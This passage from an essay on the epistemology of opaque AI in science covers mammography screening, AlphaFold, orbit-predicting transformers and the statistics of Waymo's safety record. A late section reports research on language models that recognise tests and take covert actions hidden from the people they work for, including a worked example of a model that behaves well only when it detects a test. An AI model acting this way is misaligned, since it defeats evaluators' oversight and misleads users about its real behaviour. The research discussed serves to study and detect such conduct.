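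Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. AI reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent and hardly increased false alarms. These figures did not show whether the extra cancers mattered, since screening also finds some that would never have caused harm. The main result, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore concerned interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which is good evidence that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers much but does not establish that AI lowered it.

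MASAI supports London and the reliabilists on an important point, with a kind of evidence that the pneumonia networks never had. Nobody had to explain how the system recognised a tumour in order to show that radiologists could safely use it to halve much of their reading. Mammography is also an easier case than pneumonia, because a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer regardless of her later treatment, whereas a death from pneumonia depends on the treatment.

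The trial tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine and experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden. It has not shown whether using the AI in screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. Its result comes from the version of the software that the radiologists used. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the new version may have the same test score but miss different cancers.

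## AlphaFold and a model of planetary orbits

AlphaFold is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Laboratories can check its predictions directly, whereas the pneumonia researchers could not check what would happen to patients at home. Most have held up well, but nobody has extracted a general principle of protein folding from the network. Philosophers disagree about whether AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.

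### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. In water the chain folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can work out the shape, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but this is slow and expensive. By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for this work, held about 170,000 experimental structures.

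AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, takes the order of a protein's amino acids and outputs a position for each atom. It starts by searching databases for similar sequences in other species. Suppose that species with a bulky amino acid at position 40 tend to have a small one at position 112, and vice versa. The two positions probably touch, since a larger amino acid at one leaves less room at the other. DeepMind trained the network on structures from the archive to turn many such clues into coordinates.

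Researchers test such methods in a blind competition called CASP, held every two years since 1994. The organisers find proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet published and give the teams only the sequences, so nobody can train a network on the answers or adjust it until it reproduces them. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* credits the wide adoption of AlphaFold to these competitions and to the many experimental checks that followed.

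AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances from that amino acid to its neighbours would match experiment. It is an estimate of the average of the percentages of distances that would be right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. For example, percentages of 60, 80, 90 and 98 would give a score of 82. When the score is above 70, the backbone is usually right, though the side chains that stick out from it may not be. When it is above 90, the prediction is likely to agree closely with experiment. Low scores often mark stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape.

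The confidence score is also an output of the network, so it needs testing too. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data and found that many matched remarkably well, but some with very high confidence scores had parts in the wrong place. They recommend treating the predictions as valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. AlphaFold has largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's final shape. As an article from 4S, a society for the social study of science, points out, it does not explain how a protein reaches that shape. Many news reports nevertheless announced that AlphaFold had solved the protein-folding problem.

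### Altering a binding site

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the shape of a protein together with such a molecule, as do its rivals RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in about 81 per cent of cases, while the best earlier neural network did so in 38 per cent. When users also specified the pocket, AlphaFold 3 reached 93 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for a conventional program that calculates physical forces. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* calls these results impressive but mentions a persistent worry that the benchmarks may overlap with the training data.

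In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested the networks by changing proteins so that a molecule should no longer bind. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket help to hold ATP, which has a negative charge. All four networks predicted well how ATP sits in the unchanged protein, and AlphaFold 3 was within 0.2 ångström.

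Masters and his colleagues then replaced every amino acid that touches ATP with glycine, the smallest one. This removed the positive charges and nearly everything else that held the molecule, yet all four networks still placed ATP in the same position. Next they filled the pocket with eleven phenylalanines, whose bulky rings should have pushed ATP out. Some of the networks moved it a little, but RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 kept it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. In a third set of changes, they replaced each amino acid with one that had very different properties, and again the predicted position of ATP mostly stayed the same.

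CDK2 with ATP was in the networks' training data, so they might have memorised it. But the result was much the same for MEK1, a protein bound to a drug-like molecule that was not in the training data. Three of the four networks kept the molecule in nearly the same position after every change, and the fourth, RoseTTAFold, had failed even on the unaltered protein. Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. Among its confident predictions, 78 per cent were correct for the unaltered proteins, and between 42 and 52 per cent still had the molecule in its original position after the changes.

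This again applies Woodward's test, here to a binding site. The evidence is limited because Masters and his colleagues did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, and some of them might still hold the molecule loosely. The networks also have to put the molecule somewhere, because they cannot output "it does not bind". Overlapping atoms are still errors, because they are impossible whether or not the molecule binds. The networks were, however, somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar, which made it bind less strongly to its pocket, Chai-1 moved the sugar out at once and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually.

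A network can have this fault and still be very useful. *Large scale prospective evaluation* describes earlier searches for drug-like molecules in which AlphaFold 2's predicted structures led to about as many good candidates as experimental structures did. Natural proteins resemble those in the training data, unlike the pockets in Masters's experiments. The fault matters most to someone designing a new protein or trying to find out whether a mutation will stop a drug from working.

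### A trilemma about scientific knowledge

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the philosopher Zakharova (2024) argues that AlphaFold forces us to give up one of three plausible claims:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- A prediction that nobody has confirmed is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

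Scientific practice supports the claim that AlphaFold produces knowledge. Researchers looking for drugs take structures from the database and do no experiments until much later, when they test the drug rather than the structure. Astronomers also had good reason to believe in Neptune in 1846 before anyone had seen it, because they had calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

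But the astronomers had a theory, which Zakharova considers the crucial difference. We know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because we have a theory of its orbit. Knowing that AlphaFold is usually right is more like knowing that one lottery ticket in a million wins, which isn't enough to know that a particular ticket will lose. She also imagines a guru with an excellent record of predicting Nobel-winning discoveries, whose predictions nobody would call scientific knowledge.

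Zakharova gives up the claim that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. If AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge, and unconfirmed predictions count as knowledge only if a known principle supports them, then AlphaFold must embody a principle of folding that is part of scientific knowledge even though no human knows it.

To make sense of this, she uses Alexander Bird's account, in which a community can have scientific knowledge that is not in any individual's mind. Bird requires that such knowledge take the form of propositions, come through processes that tend to filter out falsehoods, and feed into further inquiry or action. A reviewed and published result in a library can meet all three conditions even if nobody remembers it. Bird calls access by human minds the main way knowledge feeds into inquiry and action, but Zakharova treats access as incidental. If machines wrote and reviewed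 papers and other research built on them, she would count the contents as knowledge even if no person ever read them.

Her argument depends on AlphaFold containing a principle of folding, which she assumes for the sake of argument, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. A protein in a cell folds without any information about related proteins in other species, while AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on such information. A rule that infers a protein's shape from its relatives could be very accurate and still describe nothing that happens during folding, just as a flagpole's height can be inferred from its shadow but not explained by it. The binding experiments also count against AlphaFold 3 having learned general physical principles, though they concern binding more than folding.

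Bird's conditions fit the predictions better than the hidden principle. People can review, correct and use a proposition such as "This protein has this shape", but they can't do so with a principle that nobody can state. Zakharova replies that the distinction is slight, because the principle influences research through the predictions. But the same reasoning would imply that medicine knew how aspirin relieves pain long before anyone discovered the mechanism, because the mechanism's effects already led doctors to prescribe the drug.

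It would be easier to give up the claim that an unconfirmed prediction counts as knowledge only if it rests on a known principle. Zakharova considers a weaker version, on which a prediction can also count as knowledge if it comes from enough data by methods that filter out falsehoods. She objects that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable. For a reliabilist that is enough, and the lottery comparison does not show otherwise. Every lottery ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold's confidence scores vary with the evidence about each protein, and researchers have compared those scores with experimental results. On this view, AlphaFold gives us empirical knowledge of many protein shapes but no mechanistic knowledge of folding, and we don't need to posit knowledge that nobody has.

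Others would deny that the predictions are knowledge and call them hypotheses, as Terwilliger does. Zakharova says that this makes no practical difference, since scientists use predicted and experimental structures in the same way. But they don't use them in quite the same way, because structural biologists normally correct a prediction when it disagrees with a good experiment.

### Link uncertainty

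Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that an opaque model can help people understand the world, and that the main obstacle is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

Her first example is a completely transparent model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin stays where it is if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours (three out of eight, for example) are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

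Anyone can follow every step, but the board shows only that mild preferences could be enough to produce segregation, not why real cities are segregated. To explain an actual city, researchers need evidence that such preferences, rather than discrimination by institutions, led people to move. Researchers gathered some limited evidence about twenty years later. Sullivan says that people could then understand more with the model, although it was no more transparent than before.

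She also points out that scientists ignore many hidden details without losing anything, though such details matter when they bear on the scientist's question. For example, a climate model may calculate 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 in either of two ways, and a climatologist doesn't need to know which.

Whether AlphaFold helps someone understand proteins depends on what they want to understand. Thousands of experimental structures connect its predictions to real proteins, so a biologist can use a predicted shape to understand why an enzyme acts on one molecule and not another. There is no comparable evidence that anything in the network corresponds to the process of folding. Sullivan's distinction explains why AlphaFold is so helpful for understanding what an enzyme acts on but not for understanding how it folds.

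Opacity still makes the missing evidence harder to get. Sociologists could test Schelling's explanation because they knew which preference to ask people about. With a neural network, researchers may not know which causes the model has picked out, or therefore what to look for in the world. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have argued, against Sullivan, that poor understanding of networks limits what people can understand with them. Opacity and link uncertainty are separate problems in principle, but people often have to reduce the opacity first.

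### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could predict where a planet would be, but could not explain why it moved as it did. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains tides and the paths of cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law. Because the law is already known, they could compare it with what the network had learned. Nobody can yet make this comparison for protein folding.

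They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the last position, and its predictions stayed accurate a hundred steps ahead.

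Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to predict forces, on the assumption that a network that had learned the law would need only a few examples. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the predictions for the rest were poor.

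They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search through possible formulas, to find a formula that matched the network's predictions. They did this for five samples. For comparison, they ran the same search on a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force, apart from a constant factor |
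|---|---|
| Program given the true values, all samples | m₁m₂/r² |
| Transformer, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the transformer's formulas leave out distance, so they would give a planet the same pull wherever it was. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to a particular task, and had not learned one law. They found something similar with the board game Othello, where one network nearly always chose legal moves. When they trained it to reconstruct the board, it often got the position wrong, but its mistaken boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

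Symbolic regression will return some formula for any set of bad predictions, so these formulas need not correspond to anything in the network. The comparison was also uneven. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass, so the mass could not be inferred from the orbit, but the comparison program received it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each system. In the test on our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces for each planet, which made its mass irrelevant, and the network still did badly.

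A more basic objection is that the network did not need Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse and Kepler's rules were enough to predict it. This is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' point that accurate prediction is possible without the law, but it leaves open whether the network had learned something as orderly as Kepler's rules or only a jumble.

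Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Training starts with unrelated random numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so at first the network has no information about which bins are next to each other. From the trained network, they could recover only a blurred map of space. Without accurate distances, no network can calculate a force that depends on distance. They therefore built new transformers that take coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not grow.

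The result depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse off the network's internal values almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, they could read off the force almost perfectly, and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which for short time steps is roughly

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

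Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet was at (0.98, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), its acceleration is (−1, 0). Its next position is therefore (2 − 0.98 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.98, 0.199), which is on the circle.

These experiments show that transformers don't inevitably fail in this way. But Liu and colleagues used the same strength of gravity for every system. The stars in the earlier experiment had different masses, and nobody can work out an unknown star's mass from two positions. The two teams also used different tests. Even if researchers can read the force off a network's internal values, the network may not use it, and may not do well when retrained to predict forces.

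More importantly, Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Someone who did not know it would probably have chosen the network with 100 positions for its more accurate predictions, and so missed the law. The difference between the two networks would show up only in a new situation, such as a planet disturbed by another planet. Newton's law also covers that case, which is how astronomers found Neptune from its pull on Uranus.

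### Trust between scientists

Scientists constantly use results that they can't check themselves. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could vouch for all of it. He later argued that the trustworthiness of the people in a research community is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque AI does not fit this picture. She distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, whereas a scientist who trusts a colleague can be betrayed, for instance if the colleague invents data. Peer review and careful records reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, since reviewers and record-keepers have to be honest too.

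On this view, scientists can rely on an instrument they do not understand as long as someone trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. A biologist who cannot explain an electron microscope can depend on someone who can. If nobody can understand how a neural network reaches its results, trust in those results ultimately rests on a machine that nobody can hold to account.

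Koskinen considers three solutions and rejects them all. Philosophers could accept reliability as enough, as Juan Durán and others do when they defend computational reliabilism for medicine, but they would then have to explain why science needs trust between people and only reliance on machines. They could treat an AI system as a kind of colleague, but it cannot take responsibility for anything. Or they could treat a scientist and an AI system as a single agent, but the scientist would then be taking responsibility for something she does not understand.

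One reply is that scientists can often choose a transparent model that does just as well, as they could with the pneumonia data, but no transparent model matches AlphaFold. *Of opaque oracles* answers Koskinen more directly, using AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to argue that depending on AI poses no new problem for theories of how scientists know things together. AlphaFold suits this argument because people are accountable for so much of its record. Biologists trust the organisers of CASP to keep the answers secret, experimenters to report their structures honestly, and DeepMind to describe its training data accurately, and any of them could betray that trust. Song, in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, likewise traces AlphaFold's reliability to its connections with other scientific work and with research communities.

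Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, argues that scientists control a method to the extent that it meets the standards of their field and someone can follow how it produces its results. They have little control over a network that detects cancer from irrelevant marks on an image, because they can't easily see that it does so. But Ratti rejects the conclusion that machine learning pushes people out of science, since they keep control over other important parts of the work.

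These replies show that people can take responsibility for evidence that a system works without understanding how it works. That responsibility covers only the kinds of case that somebody has tested. A chemist who looks up a natural protein can rely on the people who ran the blind tests. If she asks AlphaFold 3 whether a drug will still bind after a mutation that removes a charge, nobody can tell her whether the network takes account of that change, and she will have to make the protein and test it.

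## Driverless cars and the limits of a safety record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The cars' software relies heavily on neural networks, so when a car brakes or changes lanes, Waymo's engineers often cannot trace the decision to a reason they can understand. Nobody can test the cars in every road situation either, so anyone judging their safety depends mostly on their driving record. A simple calculation shows how long that record has to be.

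### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of λ per mile, where a failure may be a crash, an injury or a death. The probability that it drives one mile without failing is 1 − λ, and the probability that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − λ)ⁿ. When λ is small, this is almost exactly e^(−λn).

If λ is high, a long run without failures is unlikely. Statisticians usually accept a one-in-twenty chance of being misled, so they look for the distance at which e^(−λn) falls to 0.05. That happens when λn = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so the number of failure-free miles needed is

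n = 3/λ.

For example, if a car has gone 3,000 miles without a puncture, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that it averages fewer than one puncture per 1,000 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but confirming that would take more driving.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the death rate on American roads in 2013, when 32,719 people died, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to run them for about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

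A single death raises the distance needed to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers to about 435 million miles. If the cars really cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, a study needs 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. If they cause 80 per cent fewer, it needs about 580 million. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

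Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish the safety of driverless cars by test drives alone before selling them. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers have a harder version of the problem. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this requirement, it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets the requirement. That much testing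 would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a stricter example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

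Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe. If that person has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, they would need to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, or have strong evidence of another kind.

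Engineers had hoped to get around this by having separate teams write two programs for the same job. If each program fails on one input in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on only one input in 10 billion. But in experiments, such programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because inputs that are difficult for one program tend to be difficult for the other. Butler and Finelli add that nobody could confirm independence at the required level, because a test for joint failures would take just as long.

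Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They stood by their argument but denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks the results. Standards often recommend stricter working methods for more critical software instead, although Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence of how well those methods work. Proof is another alternative to testing, but only for what the specification covers.

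### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of people driving in the same areas. It publishes the rates as numbers and the confidence intervals as bars on charts. The counts and intervals below are calculated from the published rates, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

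| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, when human drivers would be expected to have had 404. They were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians rather than 93, and 9 with cyclists rather than 65. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 rather than 169, perhaps because a driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all American operators of driverless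 cars, which requires no mileage figures. Its results also suggest improvements at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the data so that others can repeat the calculations. An outside company, the reinsurer Swiss Re, has also led a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in collaboration with Waymo. The study, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury.

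The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second figure depends on judgement, because the researchers had to decide which of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles an ordinary driver would have reported. They settled on 22 per cent.

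This evidence strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars get into far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the same city streets. Establishing this did not require explaining any of the software's decisions.

### The human benchmark

The crash rate for human drivers is less certain than the rate for Waymo. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal regulator, but the regulator estimates that people do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

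Location matters more, because streets in a city centre are more dangerous than those in a suburb. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. After this adjustment, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is larger in San Francisco, at 90 per cent against 71, almost entirely because the human rate is higher there. The insurance institute found the opposite pattern for reportable crashes, with reductions of 35 per cent in San Francisco and 76 per cent in Phoenix. The two analyses count different crashes, so they don't contradict each other, but the figures for individual cities deserve less confidence than the total.

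Critics can also object that the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock give alcohol as a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. Drivers of newer cars are a partial substitute, because their cars have better safety equipment. The Swiss Re study still found reductions of 86 and 90 per cent when it compared Waymo with them.

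Some of the advantage may come from having no driver to injure and from trips with nobody in the car. These factors cannot explain most of the advantage, because the injury counts include people outside the car and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Its 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation assumes no deaths. With no deaths, the rule of three would put the death rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national average for 2013. Any fatal crash that met Waymo's counting rules would be among the three in the table's first row. If all three were fatal, the upper limit would be 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, well above that average.

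The national average is a poor standard for city taxis. It includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, and it changes over time. The rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 for 2022. With that figure, a company would need only 224 million miles without a death.

The case that Waymo's cars prevent deaths therefore rests on the injury record and on reasoning about causes. The cars do not speed, and they have no driver who might be drunk. When Waymo's researchers simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Cardiologists made a similar inference when they assumed that drugs which suppressed extra heartbeats would save lives. Waymo's inference is safer because crashes that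 cause serious injuries and crashes that kill are mostly the same sort of event. Still, a fault that rarely causes a crash but usually kills someone when it does would barely affect the injury figures.

### Four assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same throughout, that failures are independent of one another, and that reporting is complete. A software update or a move to a new city can undermine each of these assumptions.

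Waymo's total pools every version of its software. Strictly speaking, an update resets the count to zero, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. Retraining a network also risks underspecification, where versions that score alike behave differently in use. At the 4 million miles a week Waymo reported earlier in 2026, a new version would need three and a half weeks without a serious injury to show that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. It would need about 16 months without a death to show that it matched the human death rate of 2013.

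Waymo tests each new version before release, and its injury reduction has been stable, at 80 per cent over the first 7.1 million miles and 82 per cent over 271 million. That is a good record for the company's update process, but it gives limited assurance about the next update. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in a row should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After 20 good updates, that is 21/22, or about 95 per cent.

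A new city changes the conditions. None of the five cities in the data gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. The published comparison also leaves out motorways, where Waymo had driven relatively little. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company issued the recall in June 2026 because cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. That autumn California banned driverless Waymos from motorways. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian news report, attributes the ban to incidents near San Francisco in which cars entered roadworks and tried to get around a police roadblock. Waymo then suspended motorway driving everywhere. Its excellent record on city streets was still accurate, but it did not cover these situations. An update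 can also change the conditions, for instance by causing the cars to take routes that they used to avoid.

The recall also shows why failures in a fleet may not be independent. One human driver may misread a closed ramp, but thousands of cars with the same software may all misread it. An update can give the whole fleet a new fault within days. An outside event can also affect several cars at once. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* reports Waymo's statement that a speeding truck hit one of its cars and pushed it into another. When failures come in clusters, the usual formulas understate the uncertainty. If a software fault appeared only during earthquakes, the number of earthquakes in the record would matter, not the number of miles. Expanding to more cities spreads the fleet across more local conditions, but it also exposes the fleet to new events, such as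 blizzards, that could affect many cars at once.

Complete reporting is Waymo's strongest point, since the law requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury or an open airbag. But Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports, and it lists the severity as unknown when it cannot get one in time. In a new city, police may be slower to release reports, and local drivers may report a smaller or larger share of their crashes than the national correction for unreported crashes assumes. A software update could change how well a car detects light contact, but it would hardly affect whether anyone notices an injury. The problem is worse for other companies, which do not have to publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

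### Systems that recognise a test

Relying on a record of tests, rather than of use, also requires assuming that the system behaves the same way in both. This is usually safe for drugs, because a pill cannot detect that it is part of a trial. Patients and doctors can, which is one reason investigators keep them from knowing who received the placebo. Cars can detect tests if someone builds them to. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. But people had written that program deliberately, and investigators could expose it by measuring emissions on the road. Waymo's crash figures avoid the problem because they come from ordinary trips with the public.

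Some language models can tell tests from real use without being programmed to, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal values to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5). This shows that the information is present in the models but doesn't establish that they act on it.

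There is evidence that some passages in a model's written reasoning affect what it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers inserted or removed passages where a model considered whether it was being tested. This changed how often the model took covert actions, meaning actions it concealed from the people it was working for. Other studies found only a correlation, in which models that mention being tested often behave more safely. In the experiment, researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed as a result.

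Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, against 11 per cent for the older model. A tester who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

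The rule of three can mislead testers when a model behaves differently in tests it recognises. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. In 3,000 tests, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.3 instead of 3, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.3), or 74 per cent. The testers would then conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model causes harm in fewer than one task in 1,000, which is false. More tests of the same kind would help only because the model fails to recognise some of them; if it recognised them all, even a million clean results would not show how it behaves in use.

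Testers of drugs and cars can usually reduce the difference between tests and use by making the tests more realistic. For a language model, the tests have to be realistic enough that the model cannot distinguish them from real use, which may be harder to achieve with a more capable model. Testers can also count failures in real use, as Waymo does, but users may never find out about a language model's covert actions, whereas a crash is hard to miss.

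## Two networks that add numbers

A language model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them, so some researchers also examine its internal computations. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers usually look for a *circuit*, a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a task. Addition is a good task for trying out this approach, because everyone knows the right answers and there are several known ways to reach them. In 2023 a team worked out almost completely how a tiny network adds. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic worked out part of how one of the company's commercial language models adds, and found that the model's own explanation of its method was wrong.

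### Adding on a clock

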